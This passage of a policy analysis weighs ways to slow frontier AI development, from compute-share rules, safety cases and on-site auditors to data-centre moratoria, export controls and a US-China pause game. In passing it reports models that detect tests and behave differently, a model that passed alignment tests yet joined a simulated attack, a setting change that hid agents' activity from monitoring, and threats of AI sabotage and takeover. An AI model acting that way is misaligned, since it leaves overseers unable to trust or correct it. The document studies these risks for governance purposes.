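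The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposed something similar the same month. If automated AI research crossed a threshold of severe risk, the government would encourage companies to move computing power and staff towards serving customers and towards research that makes AI safer or society more resilient. IFP gives no percentages and doesn't argue that this shift is justified yet. Its version might also allow much faster progress than today's, so it is far from a pause.

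Any such rule needs good records of how companies use their chips. IFP points out that companies rarely have to disclose how they divide their computing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) cites a METR finding that developers vary in how thoroughly they track the computing they use internally. An auditor can't enforce a 5% limit at a company that doesn't know its own figure to within a few percentage points.

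### Keeping the newest models out of AI research

Under the nine-month rule, a company could still sell a new model right away, so the public would probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it. That would give everyone else some time to adjust.

The rule would have more effect as progress sped up. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every six months, a nine-month-old model can handle tasks about a third as long as the newest model can. If that length doubled every month, the older model could handle tasks only 1/512 as long. In the AI Futures Project's forecasts, the rule therefore allows faster progress than the computing shares at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones. It would also delay when a model could sabotage AI research or align its successor to itself. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development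 might accept the rule more readily, since they would expect it to make little difference.

Auditors would have to know which model did each task and whether the task counted as AI research. Writing code for a training run obviously counts. It is harder to classify a model's answer to a researcher's statistics question, or a general software tool it wrote that the training team later used. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to classify such cases with practice. It would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

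The records could also be wrong. In March 2026, METR tested some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that changing one software setting disguised the source of agents' activity, so most of it would have escaped monitoring. METR thought an outsider without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems would have been very unlikely to spot the flaw. A company could use a similar trick to hide a new model's research work. A researcher could also consult a rival's latest chatbot on a phone, which would leave no trace in the employer's records.

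Another reader of the AI Futures Project's proposals objected that it's hard to say when training ends, because developers often keep adjusting a model after they start using it. If every update restarted the nine months, a company that fixed a safety flaw couldn't use its model for most of a year. If updates didn't count, a company could use fine-tuning to add new research skills to an old model. A law could allow small updates, but computing would be a poor measure of their size, because fine-tuning typically uses so little of it. Auditors would probably have to test the model before and after each update.

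### A ceiling on risk

The AI Futures Project thinks a legal limit on risk would be the ideal rule. The earlier total of about 42%, for three companies that each run a 1% risk of an AI takeover every month for 18 months, comes from treating each company's month as a separate chance of disaster:

1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 0.42

By the same calculation, the group's figure of 75% for development at full speed is equivalent to about 2.5% per company per month. Assessors would therefore have to distinguish a monthly risk of 1% from one of 2.5%. Fairly small errors would change the total a lot. A true monthly risk of 0.5% would give a total of about 24%, and one of 2% would give about 66%.

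A company would try to show that it was below the limit by writing a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It might claim, for example, that its AI agents can't start a training run unless a person approves it. As evidence, it could offer records of the agents' permissions and the results of tests in which agents tried to get around them. The AI Futures Project says companies might also need plans for emergencies, such as a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, and managers whom assessors trust to follow those plans.

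Safety cases are still new in AI. When *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* recommended them in January 2025, no frontier company had yet published one. More than a year later, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* still called for researchers to rethink how they construct safety cases, using methods from other industries where failures can kill people.

Attaching a number to a safety case is harder still. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to do this for an argument that a model was unable to help with cyberattacks. They found it difficult to quantify their confidence, although the attempt could improve the argument. A legal ceiling would require a much broader estimate, covering the risk from everything a company might do in the coming month.

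The test results behind a safety case can also mislead. Charnock and colleagues describe a version of a model called Hacker-Opus that was strongly inclined to join a simulated attack on Hugging Face, yet Anthropic's automated alignment tests found no severe misalignment in it. Charnock and colleagues also report that OpenAI's o3 model showed awareness of being tested in 2% of cases early in one stage of training and in more than 20% later. A model that detects a test may behave better than usual or hide what it can do. Evaluators inside the company could examine versions saved during training, because bad behaviour sometimes appears partway through and is not visible in the finished model.

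### Simple rules against better-aimed ones

A risk ceiling would target danger more directly than a rule about computing. Suppose a company catches a model trying to align its successor to itself. Under the computing shares, the company would move more slowly but could keep using that model. A risk ceiling would push the company to withdraw the model until it had fixed the problem. The ceiling would also reward companies for choosing safer methods, even a design that needed ten times as much computing, and would let them move faster when they had good evidence of safety.

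But a monthly forecast wouldn't encourage safety research that takes years to produce results, and it could easily miss the risk of someone stealing a model and developing it further. It would also depend on the assessors' judgement, which companies and governments would both try to influence. The AI Futures Project points out that computing shares would apply equally to every frontier company, and that an official who took a bribe to ignore a breach would be easier to catch. IFP likewise warns against creating a regulator that people are likely to misuse. Some people already suspected political targeting when an export order took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026, which suggests that the concern is realistic.

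The computing shares therefore look like the safer choice for a first law, even though they are crude. Good records would settle a dispute about whether a company used 5% or 8% of its chips for capabilities, but a dispute about whether its monthly risk is 1% or 2.5% may have no answer that both sides would accept. Assessors could still begin publishing risk forecasts that have no legal force. If they also forecast smaller events, such as agents escaping from test environments, the results would show over time which assessors deserved more weight.

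### Auditors inside the company

All of these rules need people who can see inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that outsiders with deep, secure access to non-public information assess developers' practices and verify their safety claims. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) describes how inspectors could read, but not change, a company's messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. They would start with the jobs that used the most computing. They could also limit how long AI agents work unsupervised and prevent agents from starting training runs.

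Choussat and Khoja think detecting forbidden training runs this way may be "largely trivial", because companies already keep detailed logs. That is plausible for a run that occupies thousands of chips for months, but less convincing for fine-tuning, or for a rule about which models may help with which tasks, where auditors would have to understand the work as well as find it.

The two early assessments inside AI companies were also small. Charnock and colleagues report that METR sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to test only part of its monitoring. METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, after planning for two. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine, and the AI tools they used cost roughly $400,000 to run. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant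 infrastructure data. Neither assessment checked whether a company was obeying a limit on its computing, though Charnock and colleagues list this as a possible future use of such assessments.

AI could do more of the checking. The AI Futures Project suggests that an AI auditor could read confidential records and then have its memory wiped, which might ease companies' worries about trade secrets. But METR and Redwood found that the AI agents they used at OpenAI were often unreliable, so people would still have to check any serious accusation.

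Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have a continuous presence because companies' internal systems change too quickly for occasional visits. This would matter even more during a pause, since a company could suspend a forbidden run before a scheduled visit and restart it afterwards. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and federal bank examiners are permanently on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets.

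Auditors who spend years at one company may become too friendly with it. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating them and making them wait before taking a job with a developer they have assessed, as some senior bank examiners must do for a year. Charnock and colleagues would also let companies remove sensitive details from public reports, but not findings that are merely embarrassing. When OpenAI was reviewed, it had a much broader right to redact, which covered anything non-public except an agreed description of the review's scope and terms.

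Evaluators would first take serious concerns to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board, and in exceptional cases to the government. Charnock and colleagues expect that last step to be difficult while access remains voluntary. Under a compulsory pause, auditors would need to go straight to the government, because a board that had approved a forbidden training run would have little reason to stop it.

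A company could also employ its own auditors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that such auditors could continually check the company's models, wider systems and management. They could make the company's records more accurate, but they would depend on the company for their jobs, so a government would still want outsiders to verify a pause.

The government has little capacity for this work so far. IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, $84 million a year and to let it place staff inside frontier companies. IFP previously recommended 184 employees for the center, and it treats both figures as minimums. It also thinks the government may be able to enforce limits at home by threatening legal action, without any new technology.

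The AI Futures Project recommends starting with a trial in which companies spend 5% to 20% of their computing on published safety research. Before a pause, auditors could use the trial to find out which records are missing and which exemptions companies abuse. But even well-trained auditors could check only the chips they knew about. If a company secretly rented a data centre through another firm, its records might show perfect compliance while it continued the forbidden training there.

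## Restricting data centres and chips

A data centre large enough to train a frontier model would be hard to keep secret for long. The training may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, according to Barnett. If each chip is an Nvidia H100 drawing about 1.4 kilowatts, including servers and cooling, a cluster of 100,000 needs 140 megawatts, about as much as 105,000 homes. The owner has to find land, get permits and usually connect to the grid, so officials and neighbours know about the site well before it opens.

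Barnett notes that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. Only a handful of suppliers provide the fast memory these chips need and the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. A government can therefore monitor chips and data centres much more easily than algorithms or the work of a company's researchers.

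Restrictions on hardware differ greatly in what they slow down, and some don't slow the leading American companies at all.

| Restriction | What it slows | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Construction moratorium | Growth in computing over the following years | Training on existing chips |
| Pause on permits or grid connections | New sites that need them | Running sites, and some with their own power |
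| Export controls | Foreign developers | Domestic developers |
| Chip registration and location checks | Nothing directly | Everything, until another law sets a limit |

### Export controls

Export controls slow rivals of the United States by limiting which countries and companies can buy advanced chips. They may also help American developers, because when chip factories are working at full capacity, a chip that a Chinese company can't buy goes to someone else.

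The United States has applied its controls on China unevenly. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. If those chips performed like H100s, about a ninth of them could complete the earlier example's training run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 47 days. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since said that it halted H200 shipments to China.

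Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in data centres outside China. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on this loophole on 16 November. A week later it restricted exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company accused of helping to supply China with advanced chips. The department's agents had investigated Megaspeed for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A chip can change hands many times in a year, so controls enforced this slowly probably let some chips reach China.

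Lawmakers from both parties want to add stricter rules to the annual defence bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently stop Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. It would not limit what American companies train in the United States.

### Registering chips and checking where they are

A chip register would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is. The register wouldn't stop anyone from training a model, but a government that later limited training would know which buildings to inspect and could ask an owner to account for missing chips.

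A chip register works best if it starts early. Barnett thinks tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding chips that companies have already sold, and smuggled chips may leave no formal records. If the world's stock of AI computing doubled every year, chips sold before the register began would make up a quarter of the total after two years and an eighth after three. But Barnett warns that the absolute amount matters too, since an eighth of a huge stock could still be enough for a large secret training run.

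Location checks could help keep the register accurate. A server in a known place sends a message to the chip, which replies using a secret key so that another machine can't answer for it. The server times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This can show that a chip sold to Malaysia is not in Canada, but not which building it is in. An unplugged chip can't reply at all. Nvidia has announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where their chips are, according to Lau and colleagues. An international agreement would also need to verify what the chips are computing, which location checks don't show.

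### The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill in March 2026 to stop data centre construction nationwide. They called it a "reasonable pause to the development of AI" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine Democratic co-sponsors (Broadband Breakfast, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

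According to *Section by Section*, a summary of the bill, the moratorium covers a site if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", or if its peak power load exceeds 20 MW and it has either high-performance server racks or liquid cooling. The second test would catch many large data centres that have little to do with AI. Connected facilities count as one, and the moratorium covers upgrades as well as construction, so a company couldn't avoid it by splitting a campus into small buildings or by fitting newer chips into an old one.

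The moratorium would last until Congress passed a law that expressly ended it. That law would have to meet a long list of conditions, including:

- government review and approval of AI products before release
- policies to prevent AI from displacing workers, and to share AI companies' wealth with the public
- no increase in consumers' utility bills, and no harm to the environment, from new sites
- a right for local people to approve or reject a site, union labour to build it, and no taxpayer subsidies

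Only the first condition deals with dangerous models, and it applies to release. Congress could satisfy the whole list and still let a company train a model of any size and use it internally to automate AI research. A later Congress could also repeal the moratorium with an ordinary law that met none of the conditions.

The bill would also ban exports of advanced US chips to any country without laws that protect humanity from AI's existential risks and also protect workers and the environment. Few countries, if any, would qualify today, so the ban would probably affect close allies, including some that supply parts and machines for making the chips.

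### Pauses in New York and Texas

States have moved faster than Congress. On 14 July, Governor Hochul signed an order that stopped New York from issuing discretionary environmental permits for data centres of 50 MW or more until the state finishes studying how they affect the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, according to Foley's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026). Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose data center moratorium* (2026) reports that Maine's governor vetoed a similar freeze in the spring.

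Texas matters more because developers want to build so much there. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection to the main Texas grid. In the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), he cited requests for 474 gigawatts (GW), more than five times the grid's record demand. The same day, the grid operator, ERCOT, stopped approving power for new data centres of 75 MW or more. In September Abbott also halted their environmental permits.

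Texas had resumed issuing permits by 16 November, but the National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted its own pause. ERCOT must file two reports by 10 December, and state commissioners plan to discuss them a week later. The pause is delaying fewer projects than the queue suggests. In September, ERCOT conditionally placed only 204 projects, totalling 66.4 GW, in its top tier and excluded 373 others from the first group it would study.

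The Texas pause also has gaps. About 50 counties lie outside ERCOT's region, and a site that generates all its own power may not need ERCOT's approval, according to the National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Still, the pause shows that a state can quickly interrupt construction under its existing powers, without having to argue that AI is dangerous. Abbott's successor, governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, may go further. She has called for an immediate moratorium, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

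### What voters restricted in November

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided local measures on data centres. The tracking website Data Centers on the Ballot counted 45. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reported that 33 restrictive measures had passed by early the next morning and six more were on course to pass. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) later counted 41 measures, with voters favouring new limits or requirements in 40. The totals probably differ because trackers disagree about what counts as a data centre measure. The only exception in both counts was the small town of Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review step for large industrial projects.

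Some towns banned data centres outright. Others required public approval, or paused construction for as little as 180 days. In the Midwest the most common measure was a cap on a site's power, typically 25 MW. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a site just under that cap could run nearly 18,000 H100s and train the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example in about seven weeks. The caps would block the giant campuses that companies now want, but would still allow some serious AI training.

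Voters mostly opposed data centres for local reasons rather than to pause AI development. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) describes worries about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water use and secretive officials. In Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), an organiser in Florida says people brought up utility bills and data centres at almost every door. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports that Angela Huffman, a campaigner in Ohio, said she did not oppose AI at all.

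These votes therefore aren't evidence of support for a research pause. An NBC exit poll is only slightly better evidence, because its question combined AI with data centres. It found that 56% of voters considered the two a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress.

Supporters can reply that a blocked data centre trains no models, whatever the neighbours' reasons for blocking it, but this holds only while the opposition lasts. A developer could win over people who object to high bills by paying for its own power and grid connection. UA.News' *US voters backed restrictions on data centers in 40 votes* reports that Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, supports a "conditional moratorium" that would require companies to cover all utility costs and employ only union labour. A company that met those terms could build a site of any size and train anything there. The votes also have little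 effect on projects already under way, and WVXU expects Ohio sites with permits to go ahead largely as planned.

### When leading companies would run short

A construction stop would take time to affect frontier training, and the delay would depend mainly on whether the stop covered half-built sites. The bill's summary refers to "new" projects, which may or may not include those sites.

A ban on new data centres that let companies finish those they had started would barely slow the growth of computing at first. OpenAI has secured 8 GW of capacity at a planned campus in Ohio, where construction is due to begin in 2026 and computing to come online in stages from 2028. *Public opposition to construction of new data centers in the U.S* describes a 1.3 GW site in Wisconsin for Oracle and OpenAI, which was under construction this year and should also open in 2028. If sites typically open two years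 after construction begins, a ban on new projects from January 2027 would first remove sites that would have opened in about 2029.

Now suppose that all construction and upgrades stopped on 1 January 2027. The computing used in the largest training runs has grown about 5-fold a year. A company could stay on that trend for a while by taking chips from other work or by training for longer. If it could find k times as much computing for its next big run in this way, it could keep up for

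t = ln k ÷ ln 5 years

If a company doubles the length of a training run, k = 2, which is enough to keep up with the 5-fold annual trend for about 5 months. Raising the share of its chips devoted to the run from 10% to 50% gives k = 5, enough for a year. Doing both gives k = 10, enough for about 17 months. The shares are only illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the trend would otherwise have continued and that the company couldn't rent chips abroad.

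A complete stop might therefore affect frontier AI within 5 to 17 months, and a ban on new projects only after about two years. Even then, progress would slow but not stop. Models would still improve if researchers kept cutting the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, the lowest of the earlier estimates, though researchers also need computing to test their ideas.

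Opponents argue that companies would respond by moving chips from customers to training, so the public would lose services while the dangerous work continued. According to the calculation, this could delay the effect on training by about a year. Supporters can answer that customers' payments help fund training, so a company couldn't divert chips for long without upsetting its investors. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht expects a construction ban to crash the AI market, in which case companies might run out of money before chips. Congress could also limit this shift by combining a moratorium with a minimum share of computing for customers.

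### Would construction move elsewhere?

A state moratorium would almost certainly move some data centre investment to other states. Digital Realty, which operates data centres, told Reuters that New York's pause would probably push investment out of the state. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, quoted in Higgins's *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions*, fears that it will go overseas. A federal moratorium would prevent companies from moving projects to other states and make moving them overseas more attractive.

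The export ban in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill is also meant to close the second route. If Congress passed both parts, Nvidia could sell few advanced chips abroad or for new US sites, and the world's supply of AI computing would grow much more slowly. Leicht objects that supply chains would move to other countries over time and that developers could gather existing chips there. Moving them would be slow, because chipmaking is among the most complex industrial processes. But the factories that make most of Nvidia's chips are already in Taiwan, so the ban would depend on cooperation from governments whose companies it would hurt.

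Leicht also doubts that the ban would survive negotiations in Congress. A coalition worried mainly about jobs, bills and the environment would have little reason to fight for it, and might accept a domestic moratorium alone as a victory. Chips meant for American sites would then go to foreign ones, where American regulators would have much less control over their use.

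## How long one country can pause while others continue

The most common objection to a US pause is that China would take the lead. It rests on three premises:

- China would keep improving its frontier models while American companies stood still.
- It would catch up before the pause had achieved much.
- A Chinese lead would be worse than the risk the pause avoided.

If any of these is false, the objection fails, at least against a short pause.

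### Would China keep going?

Neither the US nor China has announced anything that would limit how capable its models become, but the two governments have started to talk about the risks. Their officials discussed AI during trade negotiations in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the talks "candid, in-depth and constructive". Later that month Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House said it would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The White House also said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing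 AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

The dialogue's agenda is modest. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that, before leaving for China in November, Scott Bessent said the two sides would try to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Public reports do not make clear whether the two sides have held a formal session yet.

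Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this. According to the Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". At a summit in Shenzhen the same week, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes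 linger*.

A US government planning a pause today should therefore assume that China would continue, at least at first. The AI Futures Project thinks China might later copy American restraint because it also wants AI development to be safe. Xi's remarks are consistent with that, but he gave up nothing by making them, and nobody can test the idea until the United States slows down.

### How large the American lead is

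On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, every leading model since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The more recent measurements mostly compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. Several of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the comparison gives some idea of the gap between the countries, but only a rough one. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the hacking skills of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of earlier closed models. It finds a lag of four to seven months, down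 from six to ten through most of 2025.

AISI warns that its result doesn't measure other abilities. It also doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that two American models made in April 2026. A later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart suggests matching them may be hard. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder.

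Stanford University's annual AI Index put the two countries' best models only 2.7% apart in performance (Caixin Global, 2026). This doesn't contradict the other estimates, because a small difference in score can still take months to close. Estimates in months also depend on the method. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 explains that companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has an exact American equal. Comparing it with the next American model above or below gives a gap that is too long or too short. The commentator prefers to fit smooth curves to both countries' scores.

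These figures also cover only models that outsiders can test. American companies have stronger unreleased models, such as the one OpenAI shelved in September, so the real lead may be longer. The AI Futures Project's estimate of four to eight months fits most of the evidence.

### Why a follower slows when the leader stops

The AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States halted with a six-month lead, China would need about a year to catch up, because much of its progress comes from American work. Chinese companies can distil American models by training on their outputs. They can also adopt algorithms that American researchers have published, or steal what those researchers have kept secret. After a halt, they would gradually run out of American work to copy.

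Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economics paper published in November, describes this process mathematically. In its simplest form, the follower's speed is

a + δG

Here a is the progress it makes each month through its own research, G is the gap in capability between the two countries, and δ is the share of that gap it closes each month by copying. In the full model, a also grows as the follower gets more computing power and its AI becomes more useful for research. If the leader stops when the gap is G₀, the simple version gives a catch-up time of

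T = ln(1 + δG₀/a) ÷ δ

Suppose the lead is six months and catching up takes twelve. The formula then implies that copying supplies about 80% of the follower's progress at the start. After six months, the follower would still have about 31% of the gap to close. When it caught up, it would be progressing at a fifth of its initial speed.

Gan took the six- and twelve-month estimates from the AI Futures Project, so the model shows what they imply but is not evidence that they are right. The implied share of copying, which nobody has measured directly, is also sensitive to the lead. It would be 94% if the lead were four months and 58% if it were eight.

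Chinese developers' own advances are the main reason to doubt the one-year estimate. In Gan's full model, a follower that could keep pace without copying would erase a six-month lead in six months, or in 4.4 months if it also had as much computing as the leader. China has plenty of research talent, producing 41% of top AI papers according to Caixin Global, but it has less computing. Bessent said that Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", though he was defending American chip policy at the time. A pause might also give Chinese companies more reason to invest in original research, because they could no longer copy a better American model every few months. Such investment would raise a, but Gan's model doesn't include this response.

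### What a pause alone could achieve

If a rival needs a year to catch up, a US pause has to end within a year to keep the lead. In practice it would have to end sooner, because after a full year the US would restart level with its rival and have no time left to deal with surprises.

Gan estimates that if both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe is 80% during the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. If the leader first pauses for 12 months and uses the time for safety research, the chance falls to 29%. These figures start from the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 75% risk for development at full speed, so the benefit of pausing would be smaller if that estimate is too high.

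They also assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, perhaps by using its AI for defence. If the rival's development stays dangerous until the rival finishes too, the figures are 99% for the race and 94% with the pause. Most of the benefit of a one-country pause therefore depends on what the first country to finish could do about its rival's AI, which is very uncertain.

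In the model, a foreign rival also reverses the effect of two rules for AI companies discussed earlier, a ceiling on monthly risk and a ban on using the newest AI models in AI research. With no rival, the ceiling lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the ban lowers it to 68%. With a rival racing, the chance is 80% without either rule, 97% under the ceiling and 87% under the ban. Both rules slow the leader mostly at the end, so the rival can catch up when AI models are most dangerous.

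Fixing the shares of computing at 5% for capabilities and 25% for safety reduces the chance to 41%. The AI Futures Project criticised fixed shares because most of the delay comes while models are still weak. In Gan's model, spreading the delay over the whole period helps because the leader slows down less near the end. This ranking depends on the same doubtful assumption about what happens when the first country finishes. Still, a government should consider how a rival would respond before choosing a domestic rule.

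### Stolen models and the hawks' reply

A government could make a pause safer by making its companies harder to copy. In Gan's model, halving the rate of copying extends the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, which is roughly what export controls try to do, extends it to 13.5 months. The two changes differ in size, so these figures don't show which policy achieves more for the same effort.

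Poor security also weakens the case for racing, since China could steal the models that a race produced. The AI Futures Project thinks US companies are far from being able to keep out a foreign government's hackers, so slowing down while improving security might even widen the American lead when models become most powerful.

The same reasoning applies to how much companies should publish during a pause. The group wants all AI research to be public under an international agreement, but thinks the United States has less reason to require this alone, since its rivals would benefit. This is one reason the group would limit a domestic publication requirement to safety research.

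Hawks reply that a strong lead is the best protection. Bessent said that American companies need to stay ahead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* similarly says a pause would be "unilateral disarmament". It argues that Chinese hackers have used a system built on an open-weight model against Taiwanese government websites, and that no sane leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools in those conditions.

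That description is too strong for the pause the AI Futures Project proposes, because companies would keep running their existing models for customers, including people who defend computer networks. Defenders might also get more time to prepare for each new hacking ability. AISI treats the lag of open-weight models as time for defenders to fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools without safeguards. If copying slows during a pause, rivals would take longer to match the best current models. But the hawks' concern becomes serious once rivals catch up, because American defenders would then no longer have better models than their attackers.

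Neither Bessent's remarks nor the Free Beacon article deals with theft. Staying ahead doesn't help much if the rival has stolen a copy of the model. A hawk could answer that companies should improve their security without slowing down. OpenAI's pause for security work in September suggests that this isn't always possible. But that pause lasted only 11 days, so it is better evidence for short halts than for a long pause.

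### Would a Chinese lead be worse?

Even if China took the lead, critics of a pause would still have to show that this was worse than the danger the pause avoided. People disagree about this partly because they differ on how much a pause would reduce that danger. Suppose a pause raised the chance of a Chinese lead by 20 percentage points and cut the chance of an AI takeover by 35 points, the reduction that the AI Futures Project's example treats as achievable through slower development. The pause would be a mistake only if a Chinese lead were more than 1.75 times as bad as a takeover, which is hard to believe when a takeover could mean human extinction. If the pause cut the takeover risk by only 2 points, it would be a mistake even if a Chinese lead were just over a tenth as bad as a takeover.

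People who seem to disagree about China may therefore disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control. The arithmetic also treats the two outcomes as separate, although a Chinese company could lose control of its AI too. If Chinese developers were less careful than American ones, as Gan's model assumes, letting them go first could increase the risk of an AI takeover. Someone convinced by this could still support a pause that ended while the United States was ahead.

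### If both countries paused

A joint pause could last much longer. The AI Futures Project thinks international agreements could gain years or even decades, compared with about one year for the United States alone. But each country would worry that the other was secretly continuing development.

Gan models the decision to pause as a game between two governments. In the main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both advance. If one secretly advances while the other pauses, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whether or not the other pauses. AI companies face the same dilemma.

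Monitoring can change this. Let m be the average number of times per month that inspectors would discover a secret programme, and w the number of months the other country has to respond before the cheat catches up. If inspectors find the programme in time, both countries race and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating doesn't pay if

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) ÷ w ≈ 0.383 ÷ w

But each country loses 27m to the monitoring and gains only 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so neither will accept an m above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 6.9 months.

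The response time shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips, doubling their computing power every six months in the example. The gap in capability stays the same, but a country that starts cheating later has more chips to cheat with.

| Month of the pause | Time to respond (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Can cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
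| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

Cooperation can hold until month 18.9 because the response time doesn't fall below 6.9 months before then. Even during that period it isn't guaranteed, since both countries will race if each expects the other to. With just enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive, an attempt to cheat would still succeed about 68% of the time.

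Month 18.9 comes from a calibrated illustration, not a forecast. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. Halving the cost of monitoring moves the date to month 31.8, while doubling it makes cooperation impossible from the start. If the follower got 41% of its initial progress from copying instead of 81%, cooperation would fail after month 2.5.

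The example also uses milder risks than the rest of Gan's model. With the model's own risks, cooperation can hold only between about month 6 and month 10. Before then, a renewed race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower advance than restart, so threatening to restart wouldn't deter the follower. The game also counts being overtaken as a disaster in itself. Yet in the main simulation, a leader that waits out a 36-month pause while its rival cheats still reaches the final milestone first.

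More generally, an agreement in Gan's model gets harder to keep as chips accumulate, even if nobody cheats. Governments could make it last longer with cheaper monitoring, or by requiring both countries to do the same safety research, which moves the date in the main example to month 25.5. They could also limit the chips themselves. If computing power stopped growing during the pause, the response time in the model would stop shrinking, so a construction moratorium in both countries could help them keep a joint pause going.

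## What an international pause would have to verify, and how it would end

Gan's model represents monitoring as a single number, the rate at which inspectors would discover a secret programme. Real inspectors would have to find chips in foreign countries, work out what they were doing, and check that researchers had stopped certain kinds of work. Before agreeing to a pause, governments would also want to know what would end it.

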